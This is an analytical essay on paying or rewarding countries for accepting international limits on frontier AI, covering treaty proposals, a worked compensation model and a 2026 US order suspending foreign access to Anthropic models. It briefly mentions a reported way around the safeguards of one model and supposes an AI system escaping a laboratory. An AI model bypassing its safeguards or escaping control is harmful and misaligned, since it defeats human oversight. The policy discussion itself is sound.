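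*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) cites research suggesting that rich countries may gain more from AI than poor ones, or gain sooner. The leading systems of early 2025 helped mostly with software-heavy tasks and much less with manual work, which employs more people in poor countries. If later systems replace workers on a large scale, they could erode the advantage that low wages give poor countries in world trade. Delaying such systems might even protect jobs for a while in a country that depends on clothing exports.

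Price is a more immediate obstacle. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. Subsidizing existing models might do more for people there than releasing the next one. But a limit could keep prices high if it stopped research that makes AI cheaper to run. Dennis and colleagues suggest funding research aimed specifically at lowering running costs, which may not speed up frontier development much. A treaty could exempt such research.

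A country also has to weigh these losses against its own exposure to harm. For example, banks that run on old, interconnected software are attractive targets for cyberattacks, and a country with few security engineers would struggle to recover from one.

Whether a government would want compensation for limiting AI depends on how much growth it expects from AI, as a rough calculation shows. The IMF expects AI to add about 4 percent to sub-Saharan Africa's output over ten years. Suppose half of that gain would come from stronger systems, so forgoing them would leave output 2 percent lower. In Jones's model with log utility, people with a tenth of American consumption value a year of life at 3.7 times their annual consumption. At that value, even a permanent 2 percent loss would be worth accepting to cut the chance of extinction by a little over half a percentage point. A government that believed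 the IMF should therefore want an effective limit even without payment, while one that expected growth of 10 percent a year would want compensation.

### Keeping access to chips and markets

The earliest of these proposals relies mainly on trade. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, for meeting minimum safety standards. Members would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

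Aviation already works somewhat like this. A UN agency audits each country's oversight of its airlines, and the United States can bar airlines from countries that fall short. Trager and colleagues would go further by making enforcement a condition of certification, after some lead time. A government that kept trading with an uncertified country could then lose its own certificate. This would give it less reason to leave enforcement to others.

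Developing countries could join at little cost, because the organization would offer to monitor companies for governments that lack inspectors. It or a sister body would also share safe AI technology. But low membership costs would not compensate these countries for lost growth. A compliant country would mostly just keep the trade it already had, so the plan works more like a threat of lost trade than a side payment.

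That threat could affect many goods. If a clothing factory used AI to cut fabric, an import ban might cover its shirts, although customs officers would struggle to tell which shirts to stop. A poor country that exports little and buys few chips would lose very little from being excluded, whereas a middle-income exporter could lose a great deal.

### Models, computing power or money

Dennis and colleagues cover a wider range of benefits and note that leading countries could make any of them conditional on joining a safety agreement. They sort the benefits into three groups: resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the proceeds.

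Computing power and training give a country the most independence, but they also bring it closer to building dangerous systems, much as enrichment plants did in the nuclear bargain. Access to finished models is safer but leaves the country dependent on the supplier. Companies could charge less in poor countries, as streaming services do, although customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. Governments could subsidize access instead, as donors do for vaccines.

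Money is the most flexible benefit, since a government can spend it on electricity or malaria nets if those matter more than AI. One idea is a public fund that would own shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. Another is the Windfall Clause, under which companies would promise to give away part of any enormous profits, such as those equal to a noticeable fraction of world output.

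Both ideas fit poorly with a limit on frontier AI. If the limit held profits down, the fund would shrink and the windfall might never come, so payments would fall as countries gave up more. Recipients would also have a financial reason to want faster development. Payments for restraint need a source of money that does not depend on rapid AI development.

### A halt led by the United States and China

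The strictest draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, which is less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. The ban could last for decades.

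The draft would let people keep using existing models and makes exceptions for specialized systems such as self-driving cars. But it would ban research into more capable general AI, because better algorithms have been cutting the computing power needed for a given ability to about a third each year. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. By a rough calculation, 16 of these chips running at half their peak speed would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. A university in Nairobi could keep a small cluster, but it would have to put anything above the 16-chip limit in a monitored facility.

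Scher and colleagues expect nearly all countries to follow once the United States and China agree. They suggest offering reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, then imposing economic sanctions if necessary. They don't put a price on the benefits. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

Countries that hope to gain from AI may care as much about how long a halt lasts as about what they get for accepting it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends a fixed period, after which an organization created at the start would set the conditions for resuming development safely. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties it reviews specifies when the whole treaty should end. A fixed period reassures countries that the halt will not become permanent, but companies could use the time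 to stockpile chips for when it ends.

The same proposal would let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest-built frontier data center took about that long to construct. This gives the leading countries time to respond if an outsider starts to catch up. A poorer country that had given up its chips in return for benefits would probably need much longer to replace them. In the scenario behind the recommendation, the members are the NATO countries and China, so most developing countries would begin as outsiders whom the members press to join.

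The table also includes the proposed Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges (2024), as described in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). Under this convention, an international laboratory would develop any system above a "tolerable" level of risk. Nobody could develop systems with an "unacceptable" risk until adequate safeguards existed.

| Proposal | What it offers | What it asks for |
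|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Trade in chips and AI products, help with inspections | Minimum standards, and no trade with countries that fall short |
| Framework Convention | A joint laboratory for riskier systems | No national development of those systems |
| Dennis and colleagues | Resources, access to models or money | Possibly membership of a safety agreement |
| Scher and colleagues | Security, AI infrastructure for permitted uses | No training above 10^24 operations, limits on research |
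| *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* | A fixed period, a right to withdraw | A cap on computing power for training |

### A worked bargain

None of these proposals calculates how large a payment would have to be. The following new illustration uses Jones's model with log utility. It assumes average consumption of $40,000 a year in a rich country and $4,000 in a poorer one. A further year of AI use would permanently raise consumption by 10 percent in both countries, with a 2 percent chance of killing everyone. The poorer country can build the system on its own, so without an agreement it goes ahead.

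A year of life is worth 6 years of consumption in the rich country and 3.7 in the poorer one. Multiplying these values by the 2 percent risk gives each country's expected loss.

| | Rich country | Poorer country |
|---|---|---|
| Growth lost by stopping | 10% of consumption | 10% of consumption |
| Danger avoided by stopping | 12% | 7.4% |
| Net effect of stopping | 2% gain | 2.6% loss |
| Net effect per person per year | $800 gain | $104 loss |

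These amounts are annual because both the growth and the extinction would have been permanent. Each rich person would pay up to $800 a year for the halt, and each person in the poorer country would need at least $104 a year. One rich person could therefore compensate about 7.7 poorer people. If the poorer country had more than 7.7 times as many people as the rich country, no payment would be acceptable to both.

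China and India each have a little over four times as many people as the United States. At the consumption level in this example, a country of 1.4 billion people would need at least $146 billion a year in compensation for restraint, and 340 million Americans would pay up to $272 billion. Compensating two such countries would take at least $292 billion, which Americans alone could not afford but all the rich countries together could. Compensating just one of them for a single year would take more than the $116 billion in climate finance that developed countries mobilized in 2022.

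The result depends heavily on the size of the danger.

| Yearly risk | Most a rich person would pay | Least a poorer person would accept | Poorer people each rich person could compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | $320 | $134 | 2.4 |
| 2.0% | $800 | $104 | 7.7 |
| 2.5% | $2,000 | $30 | 66 |

Both countries want to go ahead if the risk of catastrophe is below about 1.7 percent and to stop if it is above 2.7 percent, so payments matter only between these two figures. Expert estimates of the risk span a much wider range, so better evidence could change the outcome more than a larger fund would.

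A longer agreement is easier to finance. Without one, the poorer country would use AI for 13 years and accept a total extinction risk of 23 percent. To prevent all 13 years of use, a rich person would give up as much as 31 percent of consumption, or about $12,400 a year, while a poorer person would need about 17 percent, or $670, in compensation. Each rich person could then compensate about 18 poorer people. This ratio is higher than under a shorter agreement because the poorer country gains less from each additional year of AI use as it gets richer, while the rich country's losses keep growing.

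Different assumptions could overturn these results. If the value of life were strictly proportional to income, as some of the evidence suggests, both countries would want to stop at a 2 percent risk. The poorer country would also stop without payment if AI raised its consumption by less than 7.4 percent a year. If AI extended lives, both countries would be more willing to take the risk. The example also assumes that everyone agrees on the risk and trusts that the payments will arrive.

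### The access order of June 2026

Much of what the proposals offer is access, which a supplier can withdraw. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

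The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had heard of a way around the safeguards that keep Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. The company had seen the technique used to find only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order. American export controls had concentrated on chips and the tools for making them, so restricting access to AI itself was a major escalation.

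Criticism of the Trump administration's limits on new Anthropic and OpenAI models was mounting by the end of June (Combs, 2026, *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Foreign customers thus regained access on terms that an American company had settled with an American agency.

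The episode lasted less than three weeks, and Washington had made no treaty promise to anyone. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so the order would have broken a guarantee of access to the best model but not a guarantee of access to some reasonably capable one. Poorer countries could sensibly ask for the weaker guarantee, since it covers most of what a clinic or school needs.

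An unconditional guarantee would be dangerous, because somebody must be able to withdraw a model quickly if it proves unsafe. Anthropic itself wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, under a transparent legal process based on technical facts. A treaty could allow emergency suspensions but require the supplier's government to explain them to an independent panel within days and to provide a substitute at the same price. In June, those rules would have helped a hospital in any country that had just adopted Fable 5.

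Dennis and colleagues warn that a broken promise can leave recipients worse off than no promise if they have made plans around it. Companies can also change their minds. OpenAI initially capped investors' returns, with any excess going to a nonprofit that could distribute it, but by early 2025 the company was reportedly planning to abandon this arrangement. Early payment, a right to resume development, and the use of several suppliers would give countries some protection.

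### Rewarding the threat to build

In the worked example, the poorer country gets at least $146 billion a year because it can build a dangerous system. A neighbor with the same income and no AI program gets nothing, and might decide to start one. One year's payment would exceed the €109 billion of AI investment that France announced in 2025, so even an expensive program could pay for itself.

Offers of influence can have the same effect. The International Atomic Energy Agency guarantees board seats to the ten countries that the outgoing board considers most advanced in nuclear technology. Scher and colleagues would likewise consider adding countries with significant power, or with specific leverage over AI development, to the executive council they propose. A country that wanted a seat would have a reason to acquire chips first.

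Sharing technology can also make a race worse. In some models cited by Dennis and colleagues, a country that had given up may decide that it can win after all when the leader shares its AI technology. Sharing the income from AI carries less of this risk, because it makes losing less damaging without bringing the country that is behind closer to winning.

Governments could avoid rewarding threats by basing payments on income and population instead of AI capability, but this would cost more. Paying $104 a year to each of four billion people would take about $417 billion. Under the example's assumptions, a billion people in rich countries would be willing to pay up to $800 billion. But rich countries have promised only $300 billion a year for climate finance by 2035, so a universal payment looks unrealistic.

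Paying for verified actions would be cheaper. Countries would receive money for registering their chips, admitting inspectors and refusing to host prohibited training runs. A country with no AI program could do all of this at little cost, so a modest payment would be enough. It would also gain nothing by bluffing, since inspectors could see whether it had the chips to carry out a threat.

### Who would pay

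The United States would gain the most financially from a safer world, but its president has called the danger a hoax. European countries, Canada and Japan look like more willing donors. They would have to pay for restraint by countries ahead of them in AI, possibly including China, and many voters would object to sending money to a strategic rival. Each donor would also prefer to let the others pay. The ozone fund dealt with this by using the UN's scale of contributions to set each donor's share, but it was far smaller than an AI fund would be.

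Ordinary aid budgets are a poor source of money for these payments. Only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023. Taxing AI companies would be fairer, since their work creates the danger, and a tax on the use of existing models would still raise money during a halt in development. But a few governments would collect most of the revenue, and they would face pressure to spend it at home.

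Existing programs are far smaller. The United States pledged $100 million in 2024 to expand AI access and skills in developing countries. Its export bank approved about $8 million in financing for purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023. These efforts also served commercial and diplomatic goals. A government that uses cheap AI to win customers from a rival will be reluctant to withhold it from a country that breaks a safety agreement.

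### Leverage without a frontier laboratory

Countries that build no frontier AI can still make a limit on its development fail. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China stopped as well but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The United States and China would therefore need other governments to track chips, report secret projects and refuse to host them. A country that could easily attract a large data center could sell its cooperation, even if it never trains a model of its own.

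Some non-builders control parts of the supply chain. The United States has had to coordinate its chip restrictions with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. For developing countries, market size is a more important source of leverage. AI companies want customers in India, Indonesia and Nigeria, whose governments could limit public contracts to companies that accept safety rules and guarantee continued service. Smaller countries would have to negotiate together to have the same effect.

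This leverage shrinks after the leading countries reach their own agreement. Trager and colleagues think a small group may have to start first, partly because the prospect of the group going ahead without them can push other countries to settle. The best time for poorer countries to ask for benefits and voting rights is therefore before the core group has written the rules. Trager and colleagues recommend giving countries without frontier AI places on the board from the start. They also note that powerful countries may refuse to join unless they have extra influence, such as permanent seats or votes weighted by GDP.

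Leading countries could use the benefits to coerce recipients. If a country's hospitals depend on one supplier's AI, that supplier's government can demand the country's support on trade or at the United Nations. Dennis and colleagues also worry about conditions that prohibit recipients from developing competing models or using other cloud providers. A safety treaty might justify limits on very large training runs, but it would not need to make anyone buy from a particular company.

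### Building together instead of being paid

Countries that distrust promises of access could pool their money and researchers to build their own models. Companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were already pursuing frontier AI in early 2025. A group of middle powers would own its models and could offer poorer members a vote, which a side payment doesn't provide.

The effect of a shared project on the danger depends on whether the group stays within a limit. Without any agreement, a new frontier project adds another possible free driver, and its members may have to cut corners to catch up. Under a cap of 10^24 operations, a shared project could be legal and affordable. At 2025 rental prices, a training run of that size would cost roughly $1 million to $2 million in computing power, though salaries, data and failed experiments would add a lot. The model would still be weaker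 than those leading companies had trained before the cap, so the group might also want cheap access to those older models.

Other plans would move development above the limit into one international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues review three of them, including the Framework Convention. The other two set numerical thresholds. One would move development to a joint laboratory above 10^23 operations and ban it above 2.5 × 10^25, while the other would use a joint laboratory above 10^24. Members would no longer have to race one another, and a country that gave up its own project would get a share in the joint one.

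The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose nevertheless does not exempt international laboratories. Public safety institutes would examine every model above the threshold, and member governments would have to pause any that posed an unacceptable risk. This seems right, because a system that escapes from an international laboratory is as dangerous as one that escapes from a company. Joint ownership changes who shares the gains and who decides, but it makes the system safer only if the members use their control to slow down.

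A joint project would also need chips. If it bought them from American suppliers, an export order could stop it as suddenly as the June 2026 order stopped Fable 5. Including the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea would give the group some protection, because the United States needs their cooperation to enforce its chip controls.
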